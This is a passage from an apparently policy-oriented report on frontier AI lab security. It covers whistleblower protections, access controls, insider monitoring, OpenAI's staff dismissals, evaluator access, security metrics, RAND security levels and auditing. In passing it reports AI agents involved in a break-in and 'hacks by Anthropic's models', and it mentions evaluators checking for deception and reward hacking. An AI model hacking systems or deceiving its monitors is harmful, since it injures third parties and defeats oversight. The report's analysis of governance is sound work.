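| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Under the Act's general start date, from 2 August 2026 | Extends the directive to breaches of the AI Act |
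| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a proposal in August 2026 | Gives no protection unless Congress passes it |

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has two levels of protection. All of a frontier developer's employees under California contracts are protected when they report violations of the act. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. A security engineer on a test team might qualify, while a product manager who overhears the team discussing a risk might not. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

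The law, as published by FindLaw, also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally, monthly updates on each report and a yearly notice of their rights. Officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries of the reports, except those that accuse them. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). In January, AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not mention the monthly updates, yearly notices or quarterly summaries, although the company may provide them anyway.

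California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticises the law for leaving staff with the burden of reporting specific dangers, because companies do not have to disclose the details of a risk before it causes harm. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law neglects dangers from lawful federal activity. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California is still implementing the law, and its choices will matter well beyond the state.

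Federal law has a wider gap, because most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that the risks AI researchers fear may not be illegal yet. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations, but it does not cover those who have told only their employer, under a Supreme Court ruling that AIWI cites. Congress could also weaken the state rules. A draft bill from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

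In the European Union, companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. Legal protection for people who report also covers contractors, job applicants and former employees. People who go straight to the press are protected only in limited cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or they have a well-founded fear that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation. OpenAI sets out these conditions in an appendix to its policy.

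AIWI advises people to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, even internally. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably tell their employer first, so this figure does not show that going to a regulator is safer.

The two OpenAI employees might have struggled to claim SB 53's broader protection. Their warning about poor monitoring during tests did not obviously describe a danger of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the break-in that followed caused nothing on that scale. They would have had a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI was breaking the act, for example by ignoring the safety framework it must publish and follow. For that, they would have needed to know the framework well and to have kept dated copies of their warning and the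 reply.

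## Limiting access without shutting out scrutiny

Employees can only warn about problems they can see. At a lab where everyone can read every project, a researcher may notice that another team is running a dangerous test, and can reuse that team's code instead of writing it again. But a thief who takes over any employee's account can also read every project.

Suppose 1,000 employees can read all of a lab's code, and each has a 0.1% chance per year (an invented figure) of having their account stolen or stealing the code themselves. The chance that someone steals all the code within a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If the lab splits the code into 25 projects with 40 readers each, a theft is just as likely, but the thief gets only one project. The chance that any particular project is stolen within a year falls to 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or 4%. A thief who takes over an administrator's account may still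 get everything.

### Four ways to limit access

| Measure | What it prevents | What it misses | Cost in speed and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know access: people can read only what their current work requires | One stolen account exposing every project | Theft by people who do need the material | Staff wait for permission, and fewer of them notice another team's mistakes |
| Separated repositories: sensitive code has its own store and its own list of readers | Readers of ordinary code seeing the sensitive part | Copies in chats and documents | Changes that affect several repositories take longer |
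| Vetting: checks on identity, work history and outside ties before someone starts | Hiring people under false names | Pressure or bribes that come later | Hiring slows, and honest applicants may lose out because of where they were born |
| Insider monitoring: software looks for unusual use of legitimate access, such as mass downloads | Large thefts going unnoticed | Slow copying, or photographs of a screen | Innocent people come under suspicion |

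The working time a lab loses to need-to-know access depends mostly on how fast it answers requests. If the 1,000 employees each need something outside their project twice a month and lose two hours each time, the lab loses 4,000 hours a month, the working time of 25 people. If they lose 15 minutes per request, it loses the working time of about three.

Monitoring can damage trust because thieves are rare, so most of the people it flags may be innocent. Suppose 5 of a lab's 5,000 employees are stealing from it, and the software flags 80% of thieves and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 4 thieves and about 50 innocent people. Investigators should therefore begin by privately asking the person what they were working on. Someone outside that person's chain of command should approve any search of their messages. Otherwise, a manager could use the system to find out who complained.

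### Years of warnings about OpenAI's code

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had taken security concerns to top leaders and the board, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The first complaints came before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

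They worried most about how much each person could read. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's density may once have deterred thieves, but they can now use an AI agent to search it. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

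Staff chats alone can be worth stealing. In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a staff discussion forum, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its AI.

OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain the model weights. A spokesperson called OpenAI one of the world's most targeted organisations and said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. This is consistent with the staff's complaint, since the weights can be well protected while hundreds of people can read code that would help a competitor.

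OpenAI tightened some rules after accusing DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of copying its models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", said a person close to its security team in a Financial Times report excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. AiNews, drawing on the same report, lists fingerprint scans, offline computers and required approval for outside internet connections. OpenAI also used "tents", groups of cleared staff who may discuss a project only with each other. These measures make spying harder but do little against distillation, because a competitor can collect a model's answers as an ordinary customer.

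On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer who is a Saudi national. He is charged with installing a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. The charge has not been proven, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

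If the filing is accurate, splitting the code would not have helped, because the recorder was in a meeting room and the documents were about travel. The AI tool is the more general problem. Before such tools, an employee had to know where a document was or ask a colleague, who might wonder why they wanted it. A tool that searches everything its user has permission to read removes both obstacles, so a company should check who can read what before introducing one.

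Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, now leads an effort to secure the company's internal systems. One of Reuters' sources said he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. That is a large commitment, but it came after the Hugging Face break-in and more than three years after the first reported complaints. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

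### Under 72 hours to the repository

In July 2026 researchers from Hacktron, the security firm that OpenAI brought in that November, tested how much access they could gain from one OpenAI account. They found a first flaw and reached the internal monorepo in less than 72 hours, with help from Anthropic's Claude models, according to Plumb (2026) in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. They got in through an employee's account, proposed one harmless change to the code as proof, and stopped without reading the source code. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after they reported the problem.

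This is stronger evidence than the staff complaints, because the researchers showed that an outsider could get in. It doesn't show how much an outsider could have taken, since the researchers did not try to take anything.

A monorepo is hard to divide later. GitHub sets read access for a whole repository, as Plumb explains, so a company cannot hide one folder from people who can read the rest. The company can require a colleague to approve each change, which makes sabotage harder but does not stop an intruder from reading the code.

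Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should start by asking what a coding agent's credential lets it read, change and reach. He would give each agent its own identity and a short-lived credential, so that it does not inherit all of an employee's permissions. He thinks code that needs different levels of trust may belong in separate repositories. But coding agents work better when they can search all the code.

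### What Anthropic and Meta do

Meta bars staff from other departments from the Menlo Park building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. This keeps out curious colleagues, but it doesn't stop a thief who logs in from another country or an insider who works in the building.

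Anthropic has focused more on people. It told the newspaper that it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and it has recruited from US intelligence agencies to help monitor its own staff. In a filing before its stock market listing, the company reported that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure staff after they join, which vetting at hiring cannot detect.

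Vetting employees also does not cover everyone with access. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that this happened on the day Anthropic began a limited release of the model. In March a wrong setting had revealed information about the model early, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application.

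All three lapses involved access or settings that the company controlled, and none of the published details suggests that a dishonest employee was responsible. A lab can reduce the contractor risk by giving access to named individuals instead of whole firms, and ending each person's access when their task ends. Anthropic and Meta have publicly described precautions, but neither has reported how many insiders it caught or how many innocent employees it investigated.

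### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A company spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three had allegedly given company details, including some about how OpenAI builds its systems, to an outside group that tests AI models.

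The three published their letter a week later. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR, the evaluator that examined the Hugging Face incident.

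Each of the three gives a different account of what happened:

- Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI, says the company told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. Korbak and colleagues add that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
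- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor them. He says he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and understood that senior leaders supported the work. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

All three deny leaking information to a news site about OpenAI's Astra model.

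Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but it should be easy to check whether Korbak had received a written rule against what he shared with METR before he shared it. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter describes policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. If he had received such a rule, OpenAI has a much stronger case. If the rule came later, OpenAI punished him for doing his job as he and his colleagues then understood it. The board's safety committee received the letter and could compare the dates. If Wang is right that OpenAI left her with access she had asked to give up, the company also made a mistake in her case.

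OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher, said the company dismissed him for leaking after he sent the board a memo criticising its security. He maintained that he had shared nothing secret and had kept within the company's norms. OpenAI had not responded to this account when Mowshowitz summarised it in *OpenAI #8*. If OpenAI had then written down what staff could share, the 2026 cases would have been much easier to judge.

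An employee who doesn't know what Korbak, Wang and Balesni did wrong can stay safe only by sharing less than the rules allow. Evaluators would then learn less, even though nobody had decided to restrict what they learn.

### How much outside evaluators can see

A few weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI had faced the opposite complaint. In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) told the company that, according to new reporting and research, it may have limited the independent audit of its July incident. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic had already made a similar promise.

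The programme OpenAI announced in November appears to be more restrictive. Many safety researchers thought it fell far short of Altman's commitment, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the commitment, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to create the programme.

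The access still sounds substantial. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估* reports that evaluators may consult internal models, source code and training data. Transluce, one of the evaluators, will have staff at OpenAI's offices for six weeks, according to its announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

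"Employee-level" access is a poor standard for evaluators when a lab gives its staff only the access they need. If an ordinary researcher can read one project in 25, an evaluator with the same access could miss almost everything. An evaluator who can read all 25 is as valuable a target for thieves as an administrator. It would be better to base access on the question the evaluator is trying to answer. Someone checking whether OpenAI's tests catch deception needs the tests, the results and the model, but not customers' records. Having evaluators work on site, on the lab's own machines, makes it harder for anyone to copy what they read.

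Labs and evaluators also need to agree on when findings become public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a flaw an attacker could use the next day. But without a fixed limit, a lab could hold back an embarrassing finding by never finishing the fix. An agreement could allow 30 days and let the evaluator decide whether to extend that period.

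### Rules for sharing, written in advance

A lab should decide what staff may share and with whom, who approves it, and how quickly, before an incident forces everyone to hurry. The billing lab could use these rules, though the times are suggestions.

| Material | Who may receive it | Who approves it | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and transcripts, with secrets removed | Any evaluator under contract | The employee's team leader | Same day |
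| Full logs and use of unreleased models | Named evaluators, on the lab's own machines | Head of safety, after asking a security specialist | 2 working days |
| Training methods and system design | Named evaluators, on site, if a safety question depends on them | An executive who is not judged on the launch | 5 working days |
| Facts that another organisation needs to stop an attack | That organisation | Duty officer | 2 hours |
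| Model weights, credentials and customers' records | Nobody outside, though evaluators may run tests on the weights without copying them | No exceptions | Not applicable |

If a team leader misses the deadline for the first kind of material, the employee may share it. Other late requests go to a more senior executive, because an employee should not be free to share a trade secret just because nobody answered the request. Approvals should be in writing and should cover a whole project where possible, since someone in Korbak's position might talk to an evaluator ten times a day and cannot file a form before each call.

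Three further rules would protect honest staff. A new restriction applies only from the day they receive it. Anyone who promptly reports their own mistake is corrected rather than dismissed, unless they acted in bad faith. The policy should also state that it does not limit reports to the authorities, since the law protects some of these reports.

### Tightening access in stages

A lab that locks everything at once will block work it did not know about. It is safer to start with the changes that cost least:

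1. List who can read what, including contractors, AI agents and people who have changed jobs. Remove any access that nobody has used for 90 days, after warning its owner. The kitchenware retailer could do this in a morning.
2. Ask staff what tighter access would stop them from doing. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends wide and regular surveys, so that security teams learn what people need before choosing controls.
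3. Give safety reviewers and outside evaluators their own access, so that they never have to ask the team they are reviewing.
4. Move the most valuable material, such as the weights and unreleased training methods, into separate stores. Try this with one team for a month, and have someone on call to approve urgent requests.
5. Extend the limits to other teams, with access that expires at the end of each project.
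6. Add monitoring last, after telling staff what the software records and who can see it. A lab with good reason to suspect a theft should not wait for this stage.

The third step is easy to forget because reviewers often rely on the same open access as everyone else. With stricter limits, one team's observations could also fail more often to reach the people who need them, as happened at OpenAI in May. The lab can reduce this risk by keeping an incident list that all staff can read, with the secret details removed.

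After each stage, the lab should look for signs that it has gone too far.

| Sign | How to measure it | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Workarounds | Shared passwords, and sensitive files in private chats or personal accounts | Ask what people were trying to do, and offer an approved way that is just as quick |
| Blocked reviewers | Time they spend waiting for access, and tests they skipped for lack of it | Let the reviewers in and settle the paperwork afterwards |
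| Fewer reported concerns | Reports per month, compared with the year before | Have someone outside management interview staff in the affected teams |
| Slow approvals | Share of requests that take more than a day | Approve common requests automatically and check a sample later |
| Departures | People who mention access when they resign | Compare the affected teams with others |

A drop in reported concerns is hard to interpret, because the lab may have fixed its problems. The size of the drop helps a little. If a lab normally receives 50 reports a month and people report independently, chance alone would produce a month with 30 or fewer less than 1% of the time. A drop that large right after a new restriction deserves an investigation. Staff may be afraid to speak, or they may no longer see enough of other teams' work to notice problems. A promise not to retaliate can help with fear, but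 if staff can no longer see the problems, the lab has to restore access for some of them.

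## Judging whether the process and the culture work

Like a drop in reported concerns, most of the figures that reach a board, a customer or a regulator could be good or bad news. Even a low number of breaches is weak evidence that security is working, although breaches are the harm that security is supposed to prevent.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a company has gone 12 quarters without a breach. If the chance of a breach is p in every quarter, and the quarters are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹². The highest p that would still produce it 5% of the time is the solution of

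(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

At 95% confidence, a company that has gone three years without a breach could still have up to about a 22% chance of one each quarter. At that rate, it has a 63% chance of at least one breach in the coming year. To bring the upper limit below 5% a quarter, it would need 59 quarters without a breach, or almost 15 years.

It is generous to assume a constant rate. If attackers got much better tools a year ago, only the last four quarters are relevant, and four clean quarters are compatible with a rate of up to 53%.

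The calculation also assumes that the company notices every breach.

| Share of breaches the company notices | Highest quarterly rate compatible with 12 clean quarters |
|---|---|
| All | 22% |
| Half | 44% |
| One in five | No limit |

In the last row, even a company that suffered a breach every quarter would have a 7% chance of noticing none of them (0.8¹²).

A count of security incidents depends heavily on who is looking for them. Counting public disclosures in mid-July 2026 would have missed both OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in, described in *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and the three hacks by Anthropic's models reported in *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure* (Young, 2026).

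CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that the researchers who reached OpenAI's code that month came from a small firm in India. They told the company what they had done, but thieves who found the same route would have kept quiet. One quarter in which several skilled teams tried to break in and failed is therefore better evidence of security than 12 quarters in which nobody knows whether anyone tried.

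### Six measures and how people game them

A company can learn from a few measures of how it finds and handles security problems. Each is easy to game, so someone who doesn't benefit from a good result should check it.

| Measure | Definition | How people game it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time from the first harmful action until a person recognises it; give the median and the longest | Start the clock at the first alert; leave out breaches that outsiders found | Staged intrusions whose start time the testers know |
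| Time to fix, by severity | Time from the first report of a flaw until the fix runs on the last exposed machine, given separately for critical, serious and minor flaws | Call a critical flaw serious; stop the clock when the code is ready | An outsider rates a sample again and looks at the machines |
| Repeat findings | Share of new findings with the same cause as one that staff closed in the past two years | Describe the old cause in new words; stop testing that area | Someone outside the team sorts findings by cause |
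| Overdue risk acceptances | Number of accepted risks past their expiry date, and how many days late they are | Renew everything automatically; choose distant dates | Count renewals that cite no new evidence |
| Near-miss reports | Reports of events that could have caused harm but did not, per 100 staff | Set quotas, which produce trivial reports; discourage reports to make the figure fall | Plant harmless events and count how many staff report |
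| Answers to staff concerns | Share of concerns that received a reasoned written answer by the deadline | Send a form letter; log a concern as a "question" | Ask the people who raised them whether the answer dealt with the problem |

Time to detect depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI took nine days to recognise the Hugging Face break-in, counting from the agents' first action, but only about one day counting from the alert on 19 July.

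Averages can hide the worst cases. If a lab fixes nine serious flaws in two days each and leaves a tenth open for 300 days, the average for closed flaws is two days, but it is almost 32 days and rising if the open one is included. The lab should therefore list the age of every serious flaw that is still open.

Reading the measures in pairs also helps, because engineers under pressure to shorten the time to fix may write hasty patches, and the same weaknesses will then reappear as repeat findings.

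### When reports rise from 12 to 40

Suppose the billing lab received 12 near-miss reports last year and 40 this year. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If nothing had changed and the reports were independent, a difference this large would occur less than 0.1% of the time. But the rise could be good or bad news, because

reports = near misses × share that staff report.

| Explanation | Near misses last year | Share reported | Near misses this year | Share reported |
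|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reporting | 60 | 20% | 60 | 67% |
| Worse security | 60 | 20% | 200 | 20% |

To tell whether a rise in reports comes from more near misses or better reporting, the lab can estimate the share that staff report by planting harmless events, such as a fake password in a shared file. If staff reported 4 of 20 planted events last year and 12 of 20 this year, the shares are 0.2 and 0.6. If they also reported 12 real near misses last year and 40 this year, the estimated totals are 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 and 40 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 67, so most of the rise in reports comes from better reporting.

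That estimate is rough. With only 20 planted events a year, the 95% confidence interval for the share reported is 6% to 44% for last year and 36% to 81% for this year. The number of real near misses could have been from about 27 to 210 last year and from about 50 to 110 this year. The planted events may also be easier to spot than real ones.

The lab therefore needs other evidence too.

| What to look at | Better reporting | Worse security |
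|---|---|---|
| Severity | Most of the extra reports concern small problems that staff caught early | The serious reports have risen as fast as the rest |
| Who reports | Teams that used to report nothing have started | The same few people report more often |
| Incidents that did harm | Steady or falling | Rising |
| Logs that nobody reported from | A random sample contains fewer unreported near misses | It contains as many as before, or more |

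The amount of work matters as well. If the lab now runs three times as many agents, a rise from 60 near misses to 200 would be only a slight increase per agent. Its customers would still face more than three times as many near misses, so the board should see both the total and the rate per agent.

### Asking, watching and reading

Planted events can show that staff keep quiet, but not why. Nuclear plants have a similar problem because the thefts and sabotage they most want to prevent are too rare to count. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore recommends assessing security culture directly. Its guide *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (2017) combines surveys, interviews, observation and document reviews. It builds on Schein's levels of culture, and assessors look for signs of characteristics such as vigilance among staff and oversight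 by managers.

A survey can reach everyone with little effort, but missing answers distort the result. Suppose the billing lab asks 200 people whether they would feel able to halt a dangerous test, and 108 of the 120 who answer, or 90%, say yes. Depending on what the other 80 think, the true figure for all 200 is between 54% and 94%, and frightened people may be the least likely to answer. Questions about events work better than questions about values, because almost everyone will agree that security is important, but fewer will say that they have never held back a concern.

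Interviews can uncover the reasons. An interviewer from outside the management chain might ask each employee to describe the last time somebody delayed a launch and what happened to that person afterwards. If six employees independently mention the same engineer who lost a promotion, the lab has found one of the unstated assumptions Schein describes.

An observer can sit in on release meetings and note who raises objections and whether anyone answers them. People behave better when they know someone is watching, so several visits are more informative than one. The observer can also read documents such as test logs, risk acceptances and promotion decisions, which are less affected by this because staff wrote most of them before the assessment began.

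The most interesting results are contradictions. Suppose 90% of survey respondents feel able to halt a test, but the logs contain no halts in 300 tests. People who halted tests freely would occasionally stop a safe one by mistake, so the absence of halts suggests that they are reluctant to do it or don't know how.

The IAEA designed its method to help organisations learn, and it works less well as a test. If a licence or a bonus depends on the survey, managers will coach their staff and the answers will improve before the culture does. Microsoft's survey of its own engineers has the same weakness. An outside assessor can reduce the problem by relying more on interviews and old documents, and by comparing each company with its own past rather than with other companies.

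### The EU's signs of a healthy risk culture

The European Union has put some of these ideas into its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and gives these examples of what one looks like:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
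- People can discuss and challenge decisions about serious risks.
- Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
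- The company does not retaliate against workers who take information about serious risks to the authorities.

The surveys, the use of reporting channels and the yearly notice are easy to check. The safety team's independence is harder to check, because a team can have its own budget and still be overruled whenever it objects.

The code is voluntary and the signs are only examples, so a signatory that lacks one has not necessarily broken the code. The binding obligations are in the EU's AI Act, and companies can follow the code to show that they comply. These obligations began to apply to new general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, while models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce the obligations from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

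OpenAI, a signatory, rejected its two employees' warnings after the obligations had begun but before the Commission could fine anyone. The warnings are relevant to the fifth sign, but an investigator would have to show that the company's conduct broke the Act, not just that its culture was poor.

### RAND's five security levels

None of the EU's signs describes how strong an attacker a lab could withstand. RAND, an American research organisation, defined the usual five-level scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

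| Level | Attacks the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| 2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professional hackers |
| 3 | Operations by organised cybercriminals, and theft by insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading hacking institutions, such as intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Most of the operations to which the very best of those institutions give top priority |

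On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the claim to security reviews and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said that neither was "even fully" at level 3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

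Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but outsiders may overlook hidden weaknesses as well as hidden defences. The best evidence about Anthropic comes from the company. In an August risk report, it described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It also said that no frontier developer met that standard of security. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, but Anthropic's statement about competitors is less reliable because it can't inspect their systems.

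An earlier assessment in *Closing the AI Security Gap* also put frontier labs broadly at level 3, but credited Anthropic with some level 4 measures. One allows only approved programs to run. Another limits how fast data can leave the network, though Anthropic enforces this in the network and level 4 requires it in the hardware. Such a limit gives a lab more time to detect a theft. If a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and only 20 can leave each day, a thief needs 100 days to copy them. A lab that detects the theft after 30 days has lost less than a third of the file.

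The limit would not protect a secret that fits on a few pages. In the same week, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. RAND's levels apply to model weights, so a lab could reach level 4 and still lose a discovery like that through a careless email. The levels also don't measure whether a lab can stop its own agents from attacking others.

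Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks moving up the scale would require the labs to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can reach, all of which could slow the development of models. She wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

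### Auditors and how much they can be sure of

Anthropic's reply to RAND suggests that anyone judging a developer's security needs access to internal information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use. Four assurance levels would indicate how far readers can trust the result.

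| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Anything the company conceals, and practices that differ from the documents | Already possible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; a partial view of how systems work inside, samples of logs, incident records and interviews across teams | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
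| 3, high | Years; full access to every model, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; logs that expose tampering, surprise inspections and several separate teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

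Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. They would typically report that they saw no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of tests. At level 2, they could confirm that the company followed its own release rules for a particular model, because they would have repeated some of the company's tests and read the records of its decisions.

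OpenAI's new programme of embedded assessments falls somewhere between levels 1 and 2. Transluce's six-week stay is short for level 2, but access to source code and training data goes well beyond level 1.

An audit's conclusions should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want each one to list the model version, settings and other conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those change. Maria Lind's acceptance of the refund risk works the same way. Brundage and colleagues also propose assessing slow-moving matters such as culture thoroughly once or twice a year, carrying out a review after a new release or serious incident, and using software to monitor changes in the model's behaviour.

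Independence is the harder problem, since companies usually choose and pay their auditors. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. The proposal includes waiting periods before people move between auditors and labs, public disclosure of financial ties, and research into other ways of paying auditors. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what they couldn't see. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, but they also know the work better than most people.

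### What other industries' rules achieved

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, looks at how the United States enforces security in other industries, such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. The study covers seven sets of rules by its own count, although its overview lists eight. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

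They concluded that rules need four things to work: an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for those who don't comply. Weakness in any of these causes problems. The US health department once had only 60 investigators to enforce a patient records law that covers more than a million organisations, or over 16,000 for each investigator. When the government was slow to approve cloud services, some federal agencies used unapproved ones.

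The study's clearest lesson is that companies' self-assessments can fail to reveal basic security gaps. The health department relied on self-assessments for years, and when it began to audit a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own security until audits in 2019 found that some lacked even a second login factor. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work.

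For AI, the study compares four options.

| Option | Who must comply | Security expected | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers who want federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers who choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
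| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues say that government rules may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if the danger is smaller, but they do not choose between the two. Their ratings are judgements, because they found too little public data to tell which existing rules produced the best security. OpenAI has itself called on governments to set security requirements for developers and support independent assessments, so much of the remaining argument is about how strict the rules should be and who enforces them.

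### Whether audits reward paperwork

Many security specialists think audits make companies better at passing audits than at security. Mitch and colleagues provide some evidence for this. One expert they interviewed said that detailed rules can turn security into a "check-the-box" exercise. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used to verify compliance missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses received certificates. Rules also go out of date. An official review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years. Small health care providers struggled to complete the required risk assessments.

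But the hospitals and defence contractors that went without audits did not build something better, and many skipped the basics. The objection is strongest against audits that only review documents the company selected, and much weaker against audits that test the system.

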